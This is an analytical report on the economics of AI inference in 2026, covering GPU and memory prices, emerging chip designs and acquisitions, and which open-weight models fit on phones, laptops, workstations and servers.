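GPU rental prices rose. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. By mid-October 2026, H100s were renting for $2.74 an hour in completed transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites data showing that rates had risen since January by 160 percent for the H200 and 120 percent for the B200. Nebius raised its hourly rates for four Nvidia GPUs by 17 to 21 percent on October 1, according to Scott (2026) in the Foreign Policy Journal.

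The rise was uneven. In August the investor Tunguz (2026) found that short-term B200 prices had stayed flat. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives late-November prices of $9.52 an hour for the B200 and $10.85 for the B300. These are implied prices, not recorded transactions, so they are less reliable than the H100 figure.

Yet the average price American businesses paid per million tokens fell 41 percent, from $1.15 in March to 68 cents in September, according to data from Ramp, a company that manages corporate spending (Fortune, 2026). This was partly because customers chose cheaper models, as frontier models' share of usage dropped from 53 percent in early August to 45 percent in September. The shift matches Epoch's prediction that a shortage would push everyday users toward smaller models. These figures don't show whether frontier tokens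 became more expensive, because the average can fall even when frontier prices rise.

Scarcity makes renting a chip cost more than owning one. SemiAnalysis puts the cost of owning a B200 at $1.73 an hour, less than a fifth of the November rental price. Wing's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* lists GB200 rentals from about $10.50 per GPU-hour, and at that rate Kimi K2.6 costs 33 cents per million tokens to run instead of 5.8 cents. A company that rents a new, efficient GPU could therefore pay more per token than one that owns an old GPU.

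The price a model developer charges can also be far above the cost of inference. Moonshot charges $4.00 per million output tokens for Kimi K2.6, so a request with 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out brings in $0.004 from the output tokens alone. The same request costs about $0.0005 to serve on a fully busy GB200 that the provider owns. Epoch guesses that Moonshot sells the model at close to cost, which can still be true if Moonshot rents its hardware or leaves much of it idle.

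Developers also have to pay for training. In the July 2026 essay *Ways to think about token pricing*, Evans points out that training the next model costs far more than current revenue, and that nobody knows how this cost will change or how much customers will be willing to pay. A developer whose model has no close substitute can keep a saving on inference and spend it on training. If the model is open-weight, other companies can run it and sell the same tokens for less, so more of the saving should reach buyers once there are enough chips.

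Suppliers can also take a share of the gain. Epoch reports that HBM makes up 63 percent of the component costs of AI chips, up from 52 percent in early 2024. Tunguz reports that the price of HBM3E rose 20 percent and that forecasts have the price of HBM4 doubling. If all HBM doubled in price, the components of an average AI chip would cost 63 percent more. If the chipmaker then raised the chip's price by the same percentage, the increase would cancel a 1.6-fold gain in tokens per chip. Chips that store model weights in SRAM or ROM would avoid that increase, except on any HBM they use for the key-value cache.

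## When new kinds of chip could arrive, and from whom

Some chips that avoid the rising price of HBM already work, but very few are on sale in quantity. It takes years to get from a circuit that performs well in a laboratory to machines that serve a noticeable share of the world's tokens, and many companies have run out of money or changed their plans along the way.

### From the laboratory to mass production

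A new kind of chip passes through roughly four stages. Researchers first make a laboratory device, such as one small memory array, to show that an effect works. A test chip then combines many arrays with converters, control circuits and links on a die made in a commercial factory. To turn the chip into a product, a company has to add the software, cooling and support customers need to run ordinary models on it. The last stage is volume production, which can be very large in this industry. Broadcom, for example, shipped about 800,000 TPUs in a single quarter of 2026.

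Designing a chip for an advanced process typically takes two to three years, and the factory needs several more months to produce the first samples. Taalas, which started in 2023, kept to that pace and had a working HC1 in February 2026. Products usually take much longer. Groq started in 2016, but its chips joined a major supplier's catalog only in 2026. Samsung presented HBM with built-in processors in 2021, but five years later none of its memory with processors is a mass-market product. McKinsey points out that new model designs can appear within months while chips take years, so designers have to guess what models will look like when their chips go on sale.

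| Path | Stage in late 2026 | Latest date from a maker | Evidence so far | Next obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processors on the HBM base die | Design | SK hynix presented its plan in 2026 | The company's own estimate of up to 5.15 times faster inference | GPU makers must design their chips to use it |
| High-bandwidth flash | Before the first product | Sandisk's 2025 target was samples in late 2026 and inference devices in early 2027 | Simulations; existing fast flash has about a sixth of the planned bandwidth | Bandwidth, heat and wear |
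| LPDDR with processors | Test chip, close to a product | Samsung showed LPDDR5X-PIM in 2026 | Measured decode three times as fast on an 8-billion-weight model | Phone software and a common standard |
| SRAM-based chips | Product | Nvidia unveiled Groq 3 in March 2026 | Independent speed tests and paying customers | Capacity for the largest models |
| Single-model chips | Test chip | Taalas planned to run a frontier model on HC2 in the winter of 2026–27 | A working chip with an 8-billion-weight model, tested by its maker | A large model spread over many chips |
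| Analog arrays | Test chip | TetraMem sent the MLX300 for manufacture in October 2026 | Measured accuracy on small image and speech networks | Precision, attention and capacity |

SRAM-based chips are the only ones in the table that already run large language models for paying customers. LPDDR with processors and single-model chips could follow within a year or two, because both have run a useful small model on physical chips. The Taalas date is less reliable than it looks, because Taalas set it before AMD bought the company and AMD has given no date of its own.

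Sandisk's dates for high-bandwidth flash cover only samples and first devices. A GPU maker would still have to design the flash stacks into a package and show that they survive the heat, so widespread use before 2028 would be surprising. Analog arrays are the furthest from being ready. TetraMem's newest chip holds 64 million weights, and if capacity doubled every year, reaching 8 billion would take about seven years.

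The timing of stacked designs depends on hybrid bonding, which joins dies directly through flat copper pads instead of tiny solder bumps. McKinsey reports solid production yields for simple two-layer stacks, such as the extra cache memory on some AMD processors. Nobody has yet made 12- and 16-layer HBM stacks this way at scale with high yields, and the equipment is in short supply. Some in the industry expect hybrid bonding in HBM4, but most expect it in HBM5 or later. HBM3 and HBM4 appeared four years apart, and the same gap would put HBM5 at about 2030.

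d-Matrix's Raptor, with one processor bonded to one DRAM die, is much closer to the two-layer stacks that factories can already make. Computing on the HBM base die doesn't have to wait for hybrid bonding either, since SK hynix already has its base dies made on a logic process. It mostly needs a large customer willing to design a GPU around it.

### Photonic and neuromorphic chips

Photonic chips calculate with light. In the most common design, a mesh of tiny interferometers splits and recombines beams of light. Voltages control how strongly the beams reinforce or cancel one another, so the light leaving the mesh represents the inputs multiplied by a matrix of weights. Neuromorphic chips imitate nerve cells. Each artificial neuron sends a pulse only when it has received enough input, so the quiet parts of the chip use very little energy. Patel and Singh judge both unready for frontier-scale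 models. Optical multiplication is fast and uses little energy, but noise limits its precision, and converting between light and electricity uses most of the energy. A large model's weights are also hard to fit onto an optical chip, and because there is no practical optical memory, the weights and the key-value cache would have to stay in electronic memory, which would limit decode as it does now. Neuromorphic chips avoid that problem by storing weights beside the neurons, but the largest language models designed for them are 100 to 1,000 times smaller than those in everyday use. One of the best known, SpikeGPT, has 216 million weights. Lightmatter, a photonics company that investors valued at $4.4 billion, has developed an optical processor, but most of its recent products use light to carry data between ordinary chips. McKinsey expects both kinds of computing to arrive after 2030.

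### What happened to earlier compute-in-memory companies

Mythic, an American start-up that stored weights in flash cells, made the most prominent attempt to sell analog compute-in-memory. It promised to cut the power needed for arithmetic and to avoid moving weights at all. The company ran out of money in late 2022 and had to find new investors. According to an article in Semiconductor Engineering, written before EnCharge launched its first product, nobody outside the company knows exactly what went wrong, but engineers interviewed for the article describe several likely reasons.

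Precision was one problem for Mythic's analog chips. Mythic stored a whole weight in one flash cell, and image networks commonly used 8-bit weights. Ordinary commercial flash stores only three or four bits per cell, and even those cells need careful reading. Nigel Drego, co-founder of the chip designer Quadric, said he had not heard of any analog design with an effective accuracy above about four bits. Quadric competes with analog chips, but IBM and Micron's measurements support his claim, since their chip's accuracy fell between that of 3-bit and 4-bit digital arithmetic. An executive at Expedera, another competitor, said buyers also tended to be scared away by the prospect of cells drifting as they aged.

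The early chips suited image networks, which work well with whole numbers and fixed weights. Language models then became the main market, and in long conversations much of their computation is attention, which analog arrays handle badly.

GPUs kept improving. Mythic's 2022 chip achieved 5.2 trillion operations per second per watt with 8-bit inputs, counting only the arrays and their converters. Nvidia's GB200 is rated at about 4.2 on 8-bit numbers, counting its memory and everything else in the package. The GPU's rating is a peak that real work seldom reaches, but by this measure a general-purpose chip had nearly matched Mythic's within a few years, and it could also run any model.

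Digital designs have had trouble as well. Untether AI, a Toronto company, placed small processors inside its SRAM banks, which avoids the noise of analog circuits. AMD hired its team in 2025, according to finanzen.at's *AMD bläst zur Attacke auf NVIDIA* (2026). Tesla spent years on Dojo, a training computer whose chips had large amounts of SRAM spread among the processors. Patel and Singh report that Tesla wound the program down in 2025 and that Elon Musk called its second generation an "evolutionary dead end," although reports in early 2026 suggested a partial revival. Dojo was for training, so it is weak evidence about inference, but it shows how expensive it is to develop a special-purpose chip while GPUs improve every year.

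Software has been a problem for all of them. TrendForce's *Inference Economy Arrives* (2026) describes the programming languages and other software for compute-in-memory as still undeveloped. Patel and Singh report a similar problem with commercial processing-in-memory, which offers only a limited set of instructions and needs its own software. A customer with a working GPU program has to rewrite much of it, or wait for the chipmaker to do so, before seeing any benefit.

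Newer analog companies have changed their circuits to avoid some of these problems. EnCharge measures charge on metal capacitors, which barely vary with temperature. Sagence, which uses flash as Mythic did, runs its cells at currents below a nanoamp to save power and reloads the weights if they drift too far. Its chief executive says the arrays alone would use 1,000 to 10,000 times less current per operation than conventional chips, but that precise converters reduce that advantage by a factor of ten. Sagence says it will handle attention with "proprietary methods" but hasn't described them, so it is hard to say whether its chips will suit long conversations any better than Mythic's did.

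### What the published forecasts say

McKinsey compared 13 technologies and rated four highest: smaller and lower-precision models, stacked chips, custom inference chips and co-packaged optics. Co-packaged optics moves the parts that turn electrical signals into light from plug-in modules to the chip's own package. Companies in the field estimate that this uses 50 to 65 percent less energy per bit. It would mainly help large providers, whose models are spread over many chips. Most big cloud companies are still using a simpler kind of plug-in module.

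McKinsey expects that combining the best technologies could reduce inference costs by up to a hundredfold over time. Its own ranges give roughly that figure if the savings multiply. At the low end of each range, smaller models would cut costs to 15 percent, stacked chips to 20 percent of that, and custom chips to 30 percent of what remained, about a 110-fold reduction in total. But custom chips are cheaper partly because they use low-precision numbers and better packaging, so the savings overlap and multiplying them counts some gains twice. McKinsey also advises chipmakers, cloud companies and investors, and its article invites readers to contact its semiconductor practice, so it benefits from a forecast in which many technologies need investment at once.

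TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, is more cautious. In June 2026 it forecast that GPUs would continue to dominate training and any service that runs many models, while specialized chips would take over stable, predictable inference work. It expects hardwired chips like HC1 to do best where speed matters most, models rarely change and a company needs many identical machines. TrendForce sells research on memory and servers to companies throughout the industry, so it has less to gain from any one kind of chip, but it relies heavily on what chipmakers say. Its list of start-ups entering the market still included Untether AI about a year after AMD hired the company's team.

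The outlook also repeats Taalas's cost comparison, which is more useful than the company's speed comparison. Taalas put the cost of running Llama 3.1 8B on an Nvidia B200 set up for maximum throughput at 3.79 cents per million tokens. That is only five times Taalas's figure for its own HC1 chip, although HC1 was 48 times faster for a single user.

Patel and Singh cite a forecast that Nvidia will keep 70 to 75 percent of the market for AI accelerators through the decade. They estimate that GPUs of all makes account for about 80 percent of current revenue. Both figures measure revenue, so a chip that produces cheap tokens in large quantities could have a larger share of the world's token output than of the market.

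### The Groq and Taalas deals

The two largest makers of data-center GPUs have already made deals to get into specialized inference chips. On December 24, 2025, Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired Groq's chief executive, Jonathan Ross, along with other staff. News reports put the price at $20 billion. Nvidia's annual report, as summarized in The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026), gives $13 billion at closing and another $4 billion within a year, for a total of $17 billion. The National Law Review's *Nvidia-Groq AI Deal* notes that both totals have been reported.

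Nvidia calls the deal a non-exclusive licensing agreement, and Groq still exists and sells cloud computing. In August 2026 Groq announced a $350 million funding round that Nvidia planned to join. But Nvidia recorded $14.4 billion of the price as goodwill and only $2.5 billion as technology. American accounting rules allow goodwill only when a company buys a business, so Nvidia accounted for the deal as a purchase. That doesn't settle how the deal will be treated under competition law.

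The US Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its deal with Groq to avoid an antitrust review, according to The Indian Express' *US regulators are investigating Nvidia's licensing deal with Groq*. Two people familiar with the inquiry said the department could fine Nvidia but would probably not undo the deal, and might find no wrongdoing. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal have called such arrangements "de facto mergers." Nvidia's spokesman described the deal as an example of how the American system rewards entrepreneurs. Groq's owners did well, since investors had last valued the company at $7 billion, less than half of what Nvidia paid. Whether customers also benefit depends on how Nvidia prices the chips, since Groq might have undercut Nvidia's GPUs but now supplies racks to be used alongside them.

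On August 6, 2026, AMD announced that it had agreed to buy Taalas (AMD, 2026). The purchase closed on November 17, according to a Korean report (박, 2026, *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략*). AMD's quarterly filing values the deal at about $2.9 billion in cash and shares, of which up to $1.4 billion depends on conditions. The guaranteed part, about $1.5 billion, is about seven times the $220 million that Taalas had raised from investors (Tech.eu, *AMD acquires AI chip startup Taalas for $2.9B*, 2026). AMD plans to add Taalas's technology to its Instinct accelerators and to sell systems that combine it with GPUs. SiliconANGLE expects the chips to go into AMD's Helios racks (*AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon*, 2026).

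AMD has a reason to offer hardwired chips cheaply, because they are a way to compete with Nvidia. But neither company gains from a chip that replaces its own GPUs, and both describe the new chips as working alongside GPUs. Taalas's idea of an air-cooled card that anyone could plug into an ordinary server may get less attention inside a company whose main AI product is a large rack.

Other start-ups are still independent, including MatX, Etched, d-Matrix and SambaNova. The largest is Cerebras, which listed its shares in May 2026. TrendForce reports that OpenAI has a three-year contract with Cerebras worth more than $20 billion for 750 megawatts of computing capacity. A contract that size gives Cerebras the money to grow, but commits a large part of its output to one AI developer.

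### Factories and memory makers

Most of these companies depend on TSMC, which makes Nvidia's and AMD's data-center GPUs, Google's TPUs, the Cerebras wafer, Taalas's HC1 and the base dies for SK hynix's HBM4. Samsung and Intel also run advanced factories but make far fewer AI chips for other companies. A start-up with a better design therefore has to compete for TSMC's capacity with customers who order hundreds of thousands of chips at a time.

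Single-model chips depend less on the scarcest parts of this supply chain. TrendForce notes that Taalas's HC1 needs neither HBM nor CoWoS, TSMC's method of mounting HBM beside a processor. It also uses a 6-nanometer process, several generations behind the newest. McKinsey argues that running efficient models on chips made with older processes could help countries such as China, which can make 7-nanometer chips. HC1's process is a refined version of TSMC's 7-nanometer one, so China might be able to make a similar chip, but Taalas's circuits are secret and nobody has shown a Chinese equivalent.

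HBM has only three large suppliers, Samsung, SK hynix and Micron, which also dominate ordinary DRAM. Samsung had 37.8 percent of worldwide DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Samsung сохранила лидерство на рынке памяти*, published in Russian by MegaObzor. Buyers who want processing-in-memory, computing on the base die or LPDDR with processors will probably have to buy it from one of the same three companies.

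The memory shortage gives these companies little reason to hurry. Customers are buying every ordinary chip at record prices, while SK hynix's AiM and Samsung's HBM-PIM, which add processors to the memory, store only 75 percent as much. To earn the same from each wafer, a maker would have to charge at least a third more per gigabyte for these chips, before any extra cost of design and testing.

### The memory shortage of 2026

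In January 2026, TrendForce forecast that contract prices for ordinary DRAM would rise 55 to 60 percent in one quarter (*Memory Makers Prioritize Server Applications, Driving Across-the-Board Price Increases in 1Q26*, 2026). American cloud companies had reserved much of the supply, and other buyers had to accept higher prices. The table combines this forecast with later ones for the third quarter (TrendForce, *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26*, 2026), the fourth quarter (Evertiq, *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens*, 2026), and 2027 (EconoTimes, *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter*, 2026). The last column has figures that the Chinese site IT之家, also citing TrendForce, published in October (*AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张*).

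| Quarter | Forecast rise in ordinary DRAM contract prices | Rise as reported in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First, 2026 | 55–60% | – |
| Second, 2026 | – | about 80% |
| Third, 2026 | 13–18% | about 40% |
| Fourth, 2026 | 10–15% | about 20% |
| First, 2027 | 5–10% | – |
| Second, 2027 | 3–8% | – |
| Third, 2027 | 0–5% | – |
| Fourth, 2027 | 0–5% | – |

The two columns differ, perhaps because they cover different kinds of DRAM. Compounding them gives prices at the end of 2026 between 3.5 and 4.8 times those of a year earlier. Sales figures suggest this is about right. Micron's revenue and market share, in I-Connect007's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%*, imply that the industry sold about $53 billion of DRAM in the last quarter of 2025. In the third quarter of 2026 it sold $192.6 billion, 3.6 times as much, and factories can't have expanded nearly that fast.

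The forecasts for 2027 show prices rising another 8 to 31 percent. Counterpoint, a rival research firm, expects smaller increases, with prices stable from about midyear. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) reports that industry sources expect leading makers to supply 30 to 50 percent less DRAM over the next two to three quarters. Patel and Singh cite a projection that the HBM shortage will last at least until the end of 2027.

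Memory prices hurt small buyers most. MegaObzor reports that long-term contracts cap the price of nearly half of the memory purchased, and the big cloud companies are the main signers. Makers of phones and personal computers are close to the limit of what they can pay. TrendForce's 2027 range for HBM4 is $3 to $5.50 per gigabit. At those prices, enough HBM4 to hold DeepSeek-V3 at 4 bits would cost $8,000 to $15,000, not including the processor.

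IT之家 reports that Nvidia, one of the largest memory buyers, is considering memory stacks of 8 layers instead of 12 for Rubin Ultra, its next GPU. Each GPU would have a third less memory, but the same supply of DRAM dies would be enough for 50 percent more GPUs. The shorter stacks would cost 10 to 20 percent more per gigabit, because each still needs its own base die.

TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory will take 47 percent of the major cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027, when their total spending rises by half. Spending on everything else would then have to fall by about a tenth in 2027, which is hard to reconcile with plans for more data centers, so the 68 percent may be too high. But even a smaller share would give cloud companies a strong reason to try chips that need less DRAM. The shortage might also affect high-bandwidth flash,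 because flash prices are rising too. TrendForce's forecasts for the first, third and fourth quarters of 2026 alone compound to a rise of about 70 to 90 percent.

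## What people can run on their own machines

The memory shortage also affects people who want to run a model themselves, since a machine's memory determines which open-weight models it can hold. The table shows what each kind of machine could run in December 2026 with weights stored at 2 to 4 bits. The gaming card's price doesn't include the rest of the computer.

| Machine | Memory | Approximate price | Strongest open-weight models that fit |
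|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | 8–12 GB, shared with other apps | already owned | Gemma 4 E4B |
| Ordinary laptop | 16 GB | $1,000 | Inkling 2 Mini, at 3 bits |
| Top laptop | 128 GB | $5,000 or more | Qwen3.8 27B, DeepSeek V4 Flash |
| Gaming card | 32 GB | $3,000 | Qwen3.8 27B, Inkling 2 Mini |
| Workstation | 748 GB | $100,000 | GLM 5.3 |
| Server with eight workstation cards | 768 GB | $150,000 | GLM 5.3 |
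| Rack (GB200 NVL72) | 13,800 GB | $3.1 million | Kimi K3, MiniMax-M4 |

### From phone to rack

Google's Gemma 4 E4B has about 4 billion weights. Tunguz reports that it matches GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model of May 2024, on several benchmarks, which puts phones about 23 months behind the frontier. The programmer Simon Willison found the smaller E2B version, a 2.54 GB download, fast and useful on an iPhone. Phones may soon hold larger models. According to HeadTopics' *Qwen3.8 27Bを5.9GBまで省メモリ化しつつエージェント性能を維持したAIモデル「Ternary Bonsai 2.5 27B」が公開される* (2026), the company PrismML has compressed Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B to 5.9 GB, which would fit on a phone with 12 GB of memory. But the phone would have to read all the weights from memory for every token, so even fast phone memory, at 77 GB per second, would limit it to about 13 tokens per second.

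Inkling 2 Mini, a model with 26.4 billion weights that the American company Thinking Machines Lab released in November 2026, barely fits in the memory of an ordinary laptop. HeadTopics' *Qwen3.8 27Bより高性能なアメリカ製オープンモデル「Inkling 2 Mini」が公開される＆メモリ16GBで実行できる量子化版も登場* reports that 3-bit versions run in 13 to 15 GB, which leaves a 16 GB machine little room for the operating system or a long conversation. At higher precision the model takes about 20 GB and suits machines with 32 GB, according to Xataka's *Hay un modelo de IA local que está causando furor*.

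The most expensive MacBook Pro has had 128 GB of memory since late 2023, but the models it can run have improved a lot. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracked the best open-weight model that would fit on one and generate at least five tokens per second. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks, the best score rose from 10 for Llama 3 70B in May 2024 to 47 for DeepSeek V4 Flash in May 2026. Memory bandwidth rose by only about half over the same period, so most of the gain came from the models. DeepSeek V4 Flash has 284 billion weights but uses only 13 billion for each token, and storing its experts' weights at about 2 bits each shrinks it to 81 GB. The scores are for full-precision versions running in data centers, and a compressed copy on a laptop typically scores a few points lower.

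Gaming cards run the same small models faster. Pulsed Media's *NVIDIA RTX Pro 6000 (Blackwell)* lists Nvidia's RTX 5090 at about $3,000, with 32 GB of memory and 1,792 GB per second of bandwidth. A model with 27 billion weights takes about 17 GB at 4 bits, so that bandwidth would limit the card to about 105 tokens per second. Willison got 26 tokens per second on a laptop with the previous version, Qwen3.6 27B.

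Machines that can hold the best open-weight models are much more expensive than these. Nvidia's DGX Station is a desktop computer with 748 GB of memory, but only 252 GB of that is HBM and the rest is slower LPDDR5X, according to StorageReview's *MSI XpertStation WS300 Review*. Cyrus' *DGX Station profile* gives a quoted price of about $100,000 and warns that speed is hard to predict once a model doesn't fit in the HBM. pi3g's *NVIDIA DGX Station GB300 compared with 4x / 8x RTX PRO 6000* puts a server with eight RTX PRO 6000 workstation cards at about $150,000. The server draws 7,000 watts, needs industrial power sockets and is too noisy for an office.

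GLM-5.3-Flash, a relative of GLM 5.3 with 320 billion weights, generated 20 to 30 tokens per second on two of Nvidia's small DGX Spark desktops, according to *GLM-5.3-Flash running on 2x DGX Spark (sm_121) day-0*.

### How far open models trail

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models that run on a single gaming card matched frontier models from 6 to 12 months earlier. It compared open models of up to about 33 billion weights with leading closed models on the GPQA Diamond science questions, the broad MMLU-Pro exam, the Artificial Analysis index, and LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74 on GPQA in July 2025, seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75. On LMArena, a Qwen3 model with 31 billion weights reached 1,382 that month, nine months after Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 1,367.

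Epoch cautioned that developers of small open models are more likely to optimize them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer. Its data show that small models can be uneven. Tencent's Hunyuan 4B scored 61 on GPQA in August 2025, slightly above Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 60 ten months earlier. On MMLU-Pro it scored only 52, about the same as Claude 2.1 in November 2023. Tuning for benchmarks could explain the difference, but so could the limited number of facts that 4 billion weights can store.

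Open models of any size trail closed models by less. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open models had lagged by four months on average since January on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag is longer in some subjects. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings, includes lags of about seven months for understanding photos of furniture assembly and six to seven for cybersecurity.

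In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an August 2026 SemiAnalysis study, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues argue that open models are catching up faster, taking about half as long in each era as in the one before. They divided recent history into three eras with different benchmarks, because old tests become too easy, and timed how long open models took to match an early leading model in each. DeepSeek took 8.5 months to match o1, which began the reasoning era in September 2024. In the current era of agents, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 took 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5.

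Three eras are weak evidence of a trend, and the result depends on which model starts each era. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same tests, and open models took six months to pass it. An open model that matches the first model of an era may also still trail the current best models. Kimi K3 outscored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on the researchers' benchmarks, but the researchers still prefer Fable for daily work, partly because developers can train models on tasks that closely resemble public tests.

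### Why the best open models don't fit at home

The two lags differ because the best open models have grown much faster than the memory in home computers. DeepSeek-V3 had 671 billion weights in December 2024. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, and Local Model Watch's *MiniMax-M4* (2026) reports 2.74 trillion for a model announced in December 2026. Even at 4 bits per weight, each of the last two takes about 1,400 GB or more, so it needs a data-center server with eight of the largest GPUs. The memory of Nvidia's top gaming card grew only from 24 GB in the RTX 4090 to 32 GB in the RTX 5090. When a capability first appears in a giant open model, most people can't use it at home until a developer gets it into a small one.

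That second step can be quick, at least on benchmarks. In August 2026, Tunguz reported that Qwen3.8 27B scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis index, one point above GLM 5.2, which was two months older and had 28 times as many weights. Cloutier and colleagues found that GLM 5.2 had passed GPT-5.2, which dates from December 2025. Together, these results imply a lag of about eight months for a gaming card, within Epoch's 2025 range, though this estimate is rough because it combines two different sets of benchmarks.

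Small models often reach these scores by writing much more text before they answer. On the Artificial Analysis tests, Qwen3.8 27B used 160 million tokens, compared with a median of 43 million for models in its class. Tunguz also tested three models on 25 tasks from his investment work, such as researching start-ups. Qwen3.8 27B on his own computer and DeepSeek V4 Flash in the cloud both averaged 8 points out of 9, but Qwen took 7.2 seconds per task and DeepSeek took 1.1.

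Willison saw the same tradeoff when he tested Qwen3.8 27B on adding large numbers and writing the sum in words. Switching reasoning on raised its score from 24 percent to 167 of 169, but it took much longer. However, *Viability of local models for coding* found that small models often went in circles, and that switching reasoning off made them faster, with results as good or slightly better.

### A private copy of GLM 5.3

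GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is one of the strongest open models that people can run privately. It has about 750 billion weights and uses 40 billion of them per token. RadixArk (2026) reduced it from 1,507 GB at 16 bits to 465 GB by storing the experts, which hold 96 percent of the weights, at 4 bits. The smaller version did as well as the original on two sets of mathematics problems.

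The server with eight RTX PRO 6000 cards has enough memory for this version, with about 300 GB left for caches. *GLM 5.3 NVFP4*, by ressl, gives a recipe for running the model on seven of these cards. The recipe works for GLM 5.2, which has the same design, but ressl had not yet tested it on GLM 5.3. Each card holds a group of layers, and the cards work one after another. Each token uses about 23 billion expert weights stored at 4 bits and about 17 billion other weights stored at 16 bits, which means reading roughly 48 GB. At one card's memory bandwidth of 1,792 GB per second, one user could get at most about 37 tokens per second.

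The server can produce far more tokens when it batches requests from many users. CloudRift's *Blackwell Dominates* measured about 1,650 tokens per second on eight of these cards running GLM-4.6, an older and smaller model. GLM 5.3 may be faster or slower, but the figure is a reasonable guide to the scale. If we count 24 percent of the purchase price as a yearly cost, as Epoch does for data centers, the server costs $36,000 a year. Electricity, which the table leaves out, would add at most about $5,000 a year at industrial rates.

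| Use of the server | Output tokens per year | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Always busy, many users at once | 52 billion | $0.69 |
| Busy 2% of the time, many users at once | 1 billion | $35 |
| Busy 2% of the time, one user | 23 million | at least $1,500 |

Spheron's *GLM-5.3 GPU Cloud* (2026) lists Z.ai's public price as $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens. CloudRift's test used equal amounts of each, so the comparable public price is $5.80 for a million of each. At 2 percent use, or about half an hour a day, the private server costs six times as much as the public service even when it serves many users at once. It would break even at about 12 percent. One person using the $36,000 machine for half an hour a day would generate tokens worth about $135 a year at public prices.

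Spheron, which rents out GPUs, calculates that renting a server becomes cheaper than paying the public price at 3.36 billion output tokens a month. But at the 175 tokens per second it assumes, the server could produce only about 450 million. That speed is probably far too low, since CloudRift got about 5,600 tokens per second from eight H200s on GLM-4.6.

Renting is still much cheaper than buying for light use. Spheron's November price for eight H200s was $38.96 an hour, so using them for half an hour a day would cost about $6,800 a year, although loading 743 GB of weights each time would use some of that half hour.

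Large providers pay far less. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 744B* puts the cost of owning and running a B300 server at 1.8 cents per million tokens, at 50 tokens per second per user. Most of those are cached input tokens, for which Z.ai charges 26 cents per million. Running a large model privately therefore makes sense mainly for organizations that can keep the server busy or need to keep their data on site.

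### Fable 5 on a 16 GB laptop

Pateder, in *Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029*, forecasts that an open model that matches Claude Fable 5 on benchmarks will run in 16 GB of memory by early 2029, a little over two and a half years after Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026. He expects a laptop model to match Fable 5 in real work 6 to 12 months later, in late 2029 or early 2030. Pateder assumes that models keep improving and that open models trail the frontier by about four months on benchmarks. He also assumes that laptops don't improve, which he considers conservative.

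It seems plausible that a 16 GB machine could match Fable 5's benchmark scores by early 2029. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, already outscored Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' tests, but it takes up 1,490 GB. A model with the same ability would have to fit in about 12 GB to leave 4 GB for other software. That is a 124-fold reduction, or about seven halvings, which means halving the size every 4.3 months for the 30 months to early 2029.

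*The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026) cites a study of 51 open models in which the number of weights needed for a given score halved about every 3.5 months. At that rate, the model would fit by mid-2028. But the study used five older benchmarks, so it is weak evidence about the long agent tasks where Fable 5 stands out. Osman also predicted that a model running on a 32 GB card would match GLM 5.2 by late 2027, and Qwen3.8 27B did so on the Artificial Analysis index within months.

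Several things could delay a laptop model that is as useful as Fable 5:

- **Knowledge.** At 4 bits, 12 GB holds about 24 billion weights, and a model that size can store far fewer facts than one with trillions. Web search could make up for some of this.
- **Speed.** Reasoning at greater length could close part of the gap, but a cheap laptop writes slowly, so a long task might take hours.
- **Working memory.** With a model like Llama 3.1 8B, an agent with a 100,000-token history would need about 13 GB for the cache alone. Compressed caches are much smaller, but still compete with the weights for space.
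- **Release.** Developers may stop publishing the weights of their best models. Z.ai held back GLM 5.3's weights for two weeks after the model unexpectedly learned to plan complete cyberattacks, and replaced the permissive license of GLM 5.2 with a more restrictive one.
- **Price.** The memory shortage could push 16 GB laptops above the $1,000 that Pateder assumes.

### Which machines new chips would change most

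High-bandwidth flash would make the biggest difference to which models people can run at home. A single 512 GB stack could hold all of GLM 5.3 with 47 GB to spare. Its projected bandwidth would allow up to 34 tokens per second for one user, about the same as the $150,000 server. At the speed of existing fast flash, the limit would be between 5 and 6 tokens per second. If the stacks are affordable, a desktop computer or a large workstation card could run models that now need a server.

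LPDDR memory with built-in processors would help phones and thin laptops most. A threefold speedup like the one Samsung measured would take the 5.9 GB version of Qwen3.8 27B from about 13 to nearly 40 tokens per second, but it would not let a phone hold a larger model. Analog chips are much further off, since storing the weights of Inkling 2 Mini would take more than 400 of TetraMem's newest chips.

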